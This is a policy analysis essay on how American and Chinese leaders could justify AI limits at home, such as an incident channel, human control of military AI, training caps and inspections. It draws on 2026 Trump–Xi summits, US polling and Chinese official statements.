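Foreign governments know that leaders exaggerate, so they may ignore a leader who is telling the truth. Chinese officials' claims about public opinion often look like a performance, and the Asia Society report notes that foreign observers tend to dismiss them without asking further questions.

China may have made this mistake about Japan in 2012. Tokyo's nationalist governor, Shintaro Ishihara, had announced a plan to buy three of the disputed Senkaku Islands from their private owner. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda's government bought them instead, largely to keep them away from Ishihara. Many people in China believed the two men were working together. Noda had gone ahead despite large anti-Japanese protests in China the month before. The purchase set off much bigger protests in dozens of Chinese cities, and Chinese government ships began regular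 patrols around the islands.

How much this error matters depends on what happens if talks fail. In the hypothetical weapons dispute, suppose the leader says that hardliners will accept no more than 41, and the coercer can either agree or insist on 50. If it insists, the leader will give in if the hardliners are invented, but the talks will collapse if they are real. Let q be the chance that they are real, and suppose the coercer gains 1 point for every unit above its minimum of 40 but loses 20 points if the talks collapse. Insisting is then worth 10(1 − q) − 20q on average, while accepting 41 is worth 1, so the coercer should insist only if q is below 0.3. It should therefore accept 41 even if it thinks there is a 65 percent chance that the leader is bluffing. If it lost nothing from a collapse, it should insist unless q was above 0.9.

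A coercer can sometimes avoid this gamble by offering secrecy, a slower timetable or a side payment for the hardliners, like the seller in Schelling's example who pays to cancel the bet. A leader who really is blocked has more use for such help than one who is bluffing. But a refusal doesn't prove the leader was lying, because hardliners who accept favours from an enemy may lose their own supporters.

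## What could an American president say at home to accept limits on AI?

AI limits are internationally agreed restrictions on building or using artificial intelligence. In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss some modest ones. Neither government was threatening force to get them, so an American president who accepted them would avoid the charge of yielding to an ultimatum. In Quek and Johnston's Chinese experiment, an ultimatum made backing down less popular. The president would still have to explain why Americans should hold back while competing with China, or why they should trust China to hold back too.

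Some limits require much larger concessions than others. An incident channel lets each government warn the other about a serious AI accident. A military rule keeps humans involved in decisions to use force. A training cap restricts how powerful companies may make their models, perhaps by limiting the computing power used to train them. Inspections let each side check what the other is doing.

### Who could block or undo an agreement

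A treaty on AI would need the votes of 67 senators. A president can avoid that vote by making an agreement without the Senate, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a successor can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018. Congress can also refuse to pay for an agreement or pass a law that conflicts with it. A president can give orders to the armed forces, but would probably need a new law to stop a private company from training a larger model.

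| Limit | What a president could do alone | Who could block or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Set it up and staff it | Congress, by refusing money; a successor |
| Military rule | Order the armed forces to follow it | Congress, by passing a law; a successor |
| Training cap | Ask companies to accept it voluntarily | Companies; Congress; a successor; 34 senators if it is a treaty |
| Inspections | Open government sites | Companies that own the data centres; Congress; a successor; 34 senators if it is a treaty |

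Both parties in Congress have China hawks, and in 2026 they were trying to restrict China's access to the specialised chips that AI requires. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two bills that Republicans had agreed to add to the annual defence bill. One, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism. A House committee approved a similar version by 42 votes to 0. The other would press allied countries to stop selling chip-making equipment to adversaries. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." A president who signed a training cap with Beijing could therefore expect attacks from both parties.

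AI companies have money to lobby and would have to carry out most limits on AI, but they disagree about those limits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the leading firms to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

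Support from companies that would bear the cost of a cap might reassure senators, much as endorsements from defence specialists helped arms treaties. It would probably reassure voters less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May. Their governments then planned talks for September, the first on AI since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promised benefits for workers, farmers and industry. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,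 observes that Washington promoted the summit as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine. Both governments called the result stability but meant different things by it, so each could claim its own success at home.

Officials held the AI talks in September, around the time Xi visited Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The summit produced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also promised to speed up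 work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

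None of the measures Trump and Xi announced in 2026 restricts what American companies may build. At the Shenzhen talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the administration presented the agreements

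The White House said in September that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for it. The name suits a president who says AI will be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and it lets him hold talks about AI's dangers while still presenting it as something splendid. But it could cause trouble later. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, whereas the White House uses SI for AI in general, so a president's promise to limit SI might sound like a promise to limit every chatbot.

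Bessent said that agreeing to require human involvement before any major military operation had "nothing to do with competition" with China. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy under licence. The new restrictions may have made the military rule easier for China hawks to accept, as new weapons did for arms treaties, but nothing in AsiaOne's account suggests that the administration imposed them for that purpose.

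### The argument in Washington

In mid-September Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax" and wrote that a "High IQ" president was all the country needed to manage the technology. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers then told the television network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer called the president's stance "the least popular position in America." Senator John Kennedy worried about "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems stop working for people. Senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat had already introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI.

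House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying that he had only rejected predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson also suggested that the alarm had more to do with the coming election.

The Republicans who disagreed with Trump were mostly talking about domestic rules. On September 23, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 colleagues went further and asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. They wanted it to cover testing, human control of autonomous systems and technological verification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A treaty would need the support of 67 senators, far more than the 17 who made this request.

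Trump publicly rejected limits on AI, even after agreeing to the incident channel. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

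He did accept restraint that companies chose for themselves. On September 29 he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and praised their "tremendous self-policing". The accord includes internal and external reviews of their technology and, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), measures on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six major companies signed it. In principle, companies could accept a training cap in the same way, without a vote in Congress. But any of them could later drop out, so China would have little reason to limit its own companies in return.

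### What Americans tell pollsters

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

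Other polls found strong support for rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and they preferred standards by 78 percent to 8. They also preferred standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66 percent to 21. The institute's participants came from opt-in online panels, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

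It is harder to tell how much Americans would give up for safety. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey that asked registered voters about developing AI carefully versus staying ahead of China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll.

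| Poll | What people might have to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Possibly the American lead over China | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Possibly falling behind other countries | Split on whether slowing down was acceptable |
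| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Faster AI development | 86 percent supported independent safety standards, 9 percent opposed them |

The Change Research and Politico results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because "stricter rules" sounds less drastic than slowing down. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were still divided over whether to risk falling behind.

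None of these questions was about an AI agreement with China. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating safety standards with allies, which 55 percent supported and 26 percent opposed. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74 percent of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Many people who want their own government to restrain AI may therefore oppose joint limits that depend on China keeping its word.

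### Was Trump more resistant than the public?

Trump was more resistant to AI rules at home than the public was. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI. Most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought neither his administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

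Trump's views were closer to those of his own supporters. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats, and the Politico poll found that his voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of other countries. But 77 percent of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation when the AI Policy Institute polled them.

The president's position may not have hurt his party much. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by The New York Times and Siena in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. But in a Quinnipiac University poll two weeks later, 71 percent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails (*Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). People can want guardrails and still vote based on food prices, so a president can probably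 ignore their views on AI for some time.

Voters therefore did not keep Trump from accepting stricter rules. He seems to have shared the view of the companies that wanted to move quickly, and the Constitution bars him from another term. The evidence is thinner for a training cap with China, and public distrust of Beijing and hawks in Congress could well stop a president who wanted one.

### Why calling AI a race makes restraint harder

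American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. If people judge a pause only by its effect on that race, the pause can't do any good. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and pauses for m months, while China pauses for a fraction c of that time. The American lead is then L − m(1 − c), which is never more than L.

If China complied fully with a four-month pause, a six-month American lead would stay the same. If China ignored the pause, the lead would shrink to two months. Someone who cares only about winning therefore gains nothing even if China complies. But a person who worries about accidents may think the pause worthwhile even if China cheats, because it would give American companies four more months to make their own systems safer.

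Trump often says that the United States is "leading by a lot", and he has used that lead as a reason to refuse cooperation. A big lead could also be a reason to accept a short pause, since a country 18 months ahead would still be 14 months ahead after giving up four. Refusing makes sense if every month of advantage is valuable, or if the first country to reach some level of AI wins outright.

The race argument changes some minds. After participants in the America's New Majority Project survey considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. Two-thirds still did not choose that option. The argument may have more influence on politicians, who expect opponents to use it against them. Schumer used it to attack Trump over chips, so Trump could expect harsher attacks if he accepted a cap.

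Trump also made his own position harder to change by saying in September that he "will never stifle the growth" of the technology. An incident channel would not break that promise, but if he later accepted a training cap, opponents could quote the promise against him, along with the word "hoax".

### Keeping the limit separate from the race

The experiments on justifying a retreat concerned islands, invasions and tariffs, so any judgement about how Americans would receive a justification for AI limits is an inference, although polls can help with parts of it.

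Bessent's claim that the military rule has nothing to do with competition is a reply to people who want the United States to win, including Trump. A president could convincingly say the same about an incident channel, because a telephone line to Beijing doesn't stop anyone from training a model. The claim would not be convincing for a training cap, which exists to slow development, or for inspections, which could reveal how American companies work.

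Even the military rule is partly a matter of competition, because a weapon that has to wait for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. The University of Maryland tested this kind of objection in a survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision. Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain the upper hand. But 74 to 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing, and in the end 74 percent supported the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties.

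That treaty would have been worldwide, with an international agency to enforce it. The Shenzhen rule is much looser. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, which leaves room for smaller ones and makes the rule easier for generals to accept.

### Keeping people in charge of machines

A president could also say that a limit keeps humans in control. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, as did 84 percent of Trump's 2024 voters. The argument would appeal to voters in both parties and to Republicans like Kennedy.

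The human-control argument fits the military rule best, and it could justify an incident channel as a way to stop a runaway system in time. It might even support a training cap, since 82 percent in the same poll agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Xi also talks about human control, so both leaders could use this argument at home without either having to claim a victory over the other.

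But 86 percent is probably well above the support for a limit that would delay new medicines or hurt American companies, because an off switch seems to have no drawbacks and the statement in the poll mentioned none. The companies could also reply that they already control their models. A president who had called the danger a hoax would need a reason for changing course. Levy and colleagues found that new information made a reversal more acceptable, and a serious AI accident would be new information that everyone could see.

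### Protecting jobs and families

Americans care at least as much about their jobs as about losing control of AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A science teacher in Utah worried about what AI would do to children. A president could tell people like them that a limit gives families time to adjust. The White House already presented the Beijing summit as a success for workers and farmers, so the approach would be familiar.

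This justification answers voters who think a deal with China has nothing to do with their lives. It might partly suit a training cap, but companies could still replace workers with existing models, so a cap on future models might not help Theusch at all. The justification doesn't suit an incident channel or a military rule, because neither would save jobs.

The jobs argument also leaves people wondering why the president needs China's agreement, since Congress could protect truck drivers with an American law. The best reply is that American companies might lose business to Chinese ones if only the United States limited AI, but that brings the race with China back into the argument. Most Americans also want AI to help the economy grow, so opponents could say that a cap would eliminate more jobs than it saved.

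### Preserving an American lead

A president might tell China hawks that limits would keep the United States ahead. An equal pause would preserve the American lead as long as China observed it. The president could also keep the chip controls while the agreement was in force, so that China would struggle to catch up secretly.

A fixed cap is different because holding both countries to the same ceiling would gradually erase the American lead, and hawks would notice. Suppose an agreement caps the ability of AI models at 100 on some scale, when the best American model is at 95 and the best Chinese one is at 80. American companies could then improve by only 5 points, while Chinese companies could improve by 20. Inspections might erase the lead faster if they exposed American methods.

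Many Americans also don't think the United States leads in AI. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats thought it was ahead. More people in each party thought China was, and *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) puts the share of all Americans who think so at more than a third. To them, a promise to freeze the current ranking would sound like accepting second place.

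Chinese leaders would also hear the argument. Koo and Quek found that American claims of victory could undermine the Chinese government's efforts to justify its own retreat. If a president boasted that a deal would keep China behind, Xi would find it much harder to sign. A president could make the case privately to a few senators instead, but they might repeat it to journalists.

### China is bound too, and Americans can check

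A president could answer distrust of China most directly by saying that both countries accept the same limits and that Americans can verify them. The president would need this argument for a training cap, since it is aimed at the 74 percent who do not trust Beijing to comply, but would hardly need it for an incident channel. The argument is weak for the military rule, because an inspector could not easily tell whether a person or a program had made a decision inside a Chinese command centre.

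Verification would also meet opposition at home. If American inspectors could visit Chinese data centres, Chinese inspectors would expect to visit American ones, and companies and security agencies would worry about losing secrets. A president would have to make the true but odd-sounding argument to hawks that letting Chinese officials into American facilities is how the United States avoids having to trust China.

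Chip tracking might reduce the need for visits. Cotton's bill is meant to catch chips that smugglers divert to China, but a similar mechanism could help show where each country keeps its computing power. Hawks already support tracking for their own reasons, which makes it easier for a president to build on. Tracking would not show what the chips were doing, though, and China would have to accept an equivalent on its own chips.

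Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google have already objected to Cotton's version, telling congressional leaders that even the impression of "deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful. To get a verified cap through the Senate, a president would probably have to overcome that lobbying and win over senators like Cotton. Those senators would likely ask for even tighter chip controls in return, and China might then refuse to sign.

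## What could a Chinese leader say at home to accept limits on AI?

Xi Jinping could accept a general principle about AI without changing what he says at home. Chinese officials often say that people must stay in control of the technology. Trump, by contrast, spent the autumn of 2026 promising not to slow AI down. A training cap or foreign inspectors would be much harder for Xi to defend, because many Chinese commentators believe the United States wants limits to stay ahead.

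### Who Xi has to satisfy

Xi leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. Formally, the party's Central Committee could replace him as general secretary, much as the Soviet Central Committee replaced Khrushchev, but no known rival seems able to organise that. China abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, and Xi has purged many senior officers, including two former defence ministers expelled from the party in 2024. The purges suggest that he can remove generals more easily than they can remove him, though they may also mean that he doesn't trust them.

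Outsiders could easily miss a threat to Xi. Khrushchev's colleagues plotted against him for months before removing him, and two months later CIA analysts were still unsure why they had done it.

Even a leader who is safe in office needs other people to carry out an agreement. The armed forces would have to follow any limits on military AI, and they say very little in public about what they would accept. The security services would worry that foreign inspectors were spies. Economic ministries and AI companies want growth and computing power, while the foreign ministry wants China to have more say over international rules. Nationalist commentators can make a concession look shameful, though they can't veto it.

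A dispute over American chips shows these divisions most clearly. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters". China's leading AI companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, which Chinese chips can't yet replace for some work. The hawks feared that buying them would make China more dependent on the United States.

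By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Nvidia had not delivered any by late May, partly because Beijing was holding up the purchases. The hawks may have persuaded Xi, or he may have agreed with them from the start.

### Would limits keep China behind?

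Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, gave Chinese critics plenty to object to. The head of Anthropic called for an AI slowdown, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Chinese nationalist news site Guancha reported in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that Amodei wanted any slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term, and wanted strict verification of any deal with China.

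The Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua made the same complaint about American companies in general: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

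Other Chinese critics looked for commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models, which anyone can download (reported in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares.

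The commentator Li Yuhua applies the objection to caps and inspections in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), which compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC that was a trap for one of the guests. Li argues that if China joins, model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification could turn American industry standards into international rules that restrict China. Li also argues that Americans will accuse China of shirking responsibility for safety if it refuses.

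Some American writing supports this suspicion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". A Chinese leader who defended a cap would have to explain how it differed from such a deal.

Chinese officials were more careful than the commentators. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony. But the ministry had used almost the same words on September 9, three days before the essay appeared, so the quotation may come from an earlier dispute. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not rule out a joint slowdown, so Xi could still accept one without contradicting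 his own government. The party could also tell the Global Times to change its tone.

### The dispute over copying American models

The ministry's September 9 statement was about distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

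The ministry replied that distillation was a common technique and that some American companies had used it on Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of "double standards" and of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power. Another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

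This dispute would complicate a training cap. A company could stay under a limit on computing power and still improve its model by copying a stronger one through distillation, so American negotiators would probably want rules on that too. If Xi agreed, nationalists could say he had admitted to theft. He would also undermine the claim that China had succeeded through its own efforts.

But the ministry left itself room to negotiate. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but did not say what they would be. In the same statement it offered talks on AI based on equality and mutual benefit. In Weiss and Dafoe's experiments, the Chinese government lost little support over vague threats of this kind, which suggests that it could drop this one fairly easily.

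### Chinese arguments for restraint

Xi has given the most authoritative argument for limits. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai in July that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically.

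Arcesati thinks Xi may not have meant "control" in the sense Western safety researchers use. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to the party's political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. Justifying limits as a way to keep control could therefore appeal to officials who care little about runaway machines, but they might not agree on which limits are needed.

China's leaders have also had new reasons to worry. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks they treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested in it as Chinese models approached the frontier. Lee points to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, which Chinese officials at first suspected was American hype. They later worried that American companies could keep such systems to themselves while Chinese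 telecoms and infrastructure remained exposed.

Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator, gave a similar reason at a United Nations meeting in Xi'an in August. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*, Sun (2026) said that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure and asked all countries to work together against misuse. Even the Global Times made a case for cooperation. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) responded to Trump's talk of leading China by arguing that the winner of a race would still face AI's dangers.

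Some Chinese scientists have endorsed specific limits. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, describe a statement in which Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing set "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues also compared 44 American and Chinese documents, leaving out international declarations to study what each country tells people at home. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But agreeing that a risk is worrying is much easier than agreeing to a cap, and the documents date from 2024 or earlier.

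### The official wording Xi could use

A Chinese leader can defend a new policy more easily by presenting it as an application of an old one. A leader could cite several official phrases to support limits on AI, but opponents could also use most of them to argue against limits.

| Official wording | What it could support | What opponents could say |
|---|---|---|
| AI "always under human control" (Xi) | A military rule, an incident channel, perhaps a training cap | Foreign inspectors would weaken China's own control |
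| Development and security as "the two wings of a bird" (Sun) | Restraint that leaves room for growth | A cap would sacrifice development |
| "Equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits" (Sun) | Identical limits on both countries | Identical limits could preserve an American lead |
| Opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" (Xi) | An end to chip controls | Washington is using safety as another excuse to restrict China |

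The language of equality goes back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposes using technological monopolies to hold other countries back. A cap that looked like an American attempt to do that would conflict with one of Xi's signature policies.

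Xi has consistently used the phrase "under human control". He repeated it beside Trump at the White House on September 24, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In its account of those talks, China added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi again called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

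That account omits the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government explained how the agreement would work. China may have considered it too vague to announce, or understood it differently. Xi could have defended it fairly easily, because he and President Joe Biden had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

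### China as a responsible power

Xi could tell people at home that China leads the world in governing AI responsibly. This would appeal to the foreign ministry, to officials who want China to write international rules, and to citizens proud of the country's standing. In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes. Trump's opposition to regulation helps, because Xi can present restraint as something China proposed and the United States resisted.

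This justification suits a general principle well. It could also support a training cap if the cap seemed to come from China or the United Nations rather than from Washington. United Nations mediation helped the Chinese leader in Quek and Johnston's experiment, but that dispute was over territory, which many participants probably already felt strongly about. Most Chinese people probably haven't thought about a training cap, so official media might influence their views on it more easily.

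Xi could defend international inspectors at home more easily than American ones. Inspectors from the global chemical weapons watchdog already visit Chinese chemical plants, so he could say China has accepted this kind of inspection before. An advanced data centre holds more valuable secrets than most chemical plants, though. Trump has also rejected global regulation of AI, and Washington would be even less likely to trust inspectors from a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai.

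### Limits for two equal powers

Xi could say that the United States had agreed to accept limits too, as China's equal. This would give him a reply to nationalists, and Chinese officials already speak this way. In May Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Shenzhen Xi spoke of "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

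The argument works for a military rule, because both armed forces would accept the same duty. Whether it works for a training cap depends on the cap's design. Amodei has suggested that countries might eventually agree on a "speed limit" for AI. Suppose the best American model scores 95 on some scale, the best Chinese model scores 80, and each country may improve its best model by at most 5 points a year. After three years at that limit, the models would score 110 and 95, so China would still be 15 points behind even though the same rule applied to both countries.

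A fixed ceiling would suit Xi better because he could honestly say that the agreement did not keep China behind. American hawks would dislike it because it would let China close the gap. If the ceiling limited computing power instead of ability, Chinese companies would need enough good chips to reach it. Otherwise, American export controls could keep them from building systems that the agreement allowed both countries to build.

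Reciprocity would also help Xi defend letting in inspectors, since Chinese officials would visit American data centres in return. Nationalists might enjoy that, but it would do less to reassure the security services, who would see American inspections as a risk even if they learned something from their own visits.

An equal agreement might also protect the reputation for standing firm that Chinese citizens valued in Yue's trade war surveys. Those surveys are an imperfect guide to how people would weigh reputation against the benefits of an AI deal, because people can notice the effects of tariffs on prices and jobs but may not notice when a safer AI model prevents an accident.

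### Social stability and party control

Xi could argue to the party leadership and the security services that uncontrolled AI threatens social stability and the party's authority. He could build on existing policy, since the party's Central Committee resolved in 2024 to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", as Siddiqui and colleagues note. After Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before companies release models and stricter rules on what they may release.

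The safest way for Xi to introduce a training cap may be to present it as a domestic regulation. Chinese companies would receive an order from their own government, and nationalists would have no foreign demand to resent. China could match an American limit without saying so. But American hawks would want proof, and a private understanding backed by Chinese regulations would give them very little.

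Stability is a poor justification for foreign inspectors. If a limit is meant to strengthen the party's control over powerful technology, letting foreigners examine that technology seems to defeat the purpose. The argument may not persuade economic officials either, since they expect AI to create growth, which the party also needs for stability. Xi told the July conference that China's core AI industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. He would have to show officials that a cap would stop something dangerous without holding back factories, hospitals and ordinary software.

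### Limits in exchange for chips

Xi could also tell AI companies and economic ministries that China had accepted limits in return for better chips. The chips would be a side payment from Washington to people who would otherwise lose from the deal. They would also give Xi concrete evidence against the containment objection, because Washington would be relaxing the controls that critics cite as proof of its intentions. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether both governments are sincere about AI talks.

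But the H200 dispute suggests that an offer of chips could fail. American rules issued in January 2026 required that the US government receive a share of the sales revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan researchers say these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. They doubt that China will accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

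The offer of American chips may also lose value over time. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. If that share keeps rising, the offer will win less support from the Chinese companies that need chips, and the security hawks will find it easier to reject it. Those companies still want more computing power, so a generous offer might win them over.

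American chips could help Xi defend a cap on AI training, though he would hardly need them to defend a general principle. But better chips would also make it easier for China to exceed the cap secretly, so Washington would have more need to inspect where they went. Those inspections would be harder to arrange, because Chinese security officials who already suspect the chips are used for spying would have to accept American inspectors as well.

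### How each country's boasts sound in the other

American claims about AI reach Chinese readers quickly. On September 13 Trump said whoever won AI would win overall, and Guancha reported the remark the next day alongside Amodei's wish to preserve the American lead. In May Bessent had said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also wanted to put American values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world". These remarks may reassure American senators, but in Beijing they support Li Yuhua's warning that American standards will become everyone's rules.

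If a US president said that a cap on AI had locked in American superiority, Xi would have trouble claiming that the two countries had signed as equals. The damage could be smaller than in Koo and Quek's trade war experiments if censors kept the remark out of Chinese media, but senior officials would still hear it.

Chinese claims can cause the same trouble in Washington. In September the Global Times cited a finding that the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent. That may please Chinese readers, but it gives American hawks a reason to refuse any pause. Xi's strongest reply to his own critics would be that a fixed ceiling on AI lets China catch up, but Senator Tom Cotton would surely quote that reply to argue against the limits.

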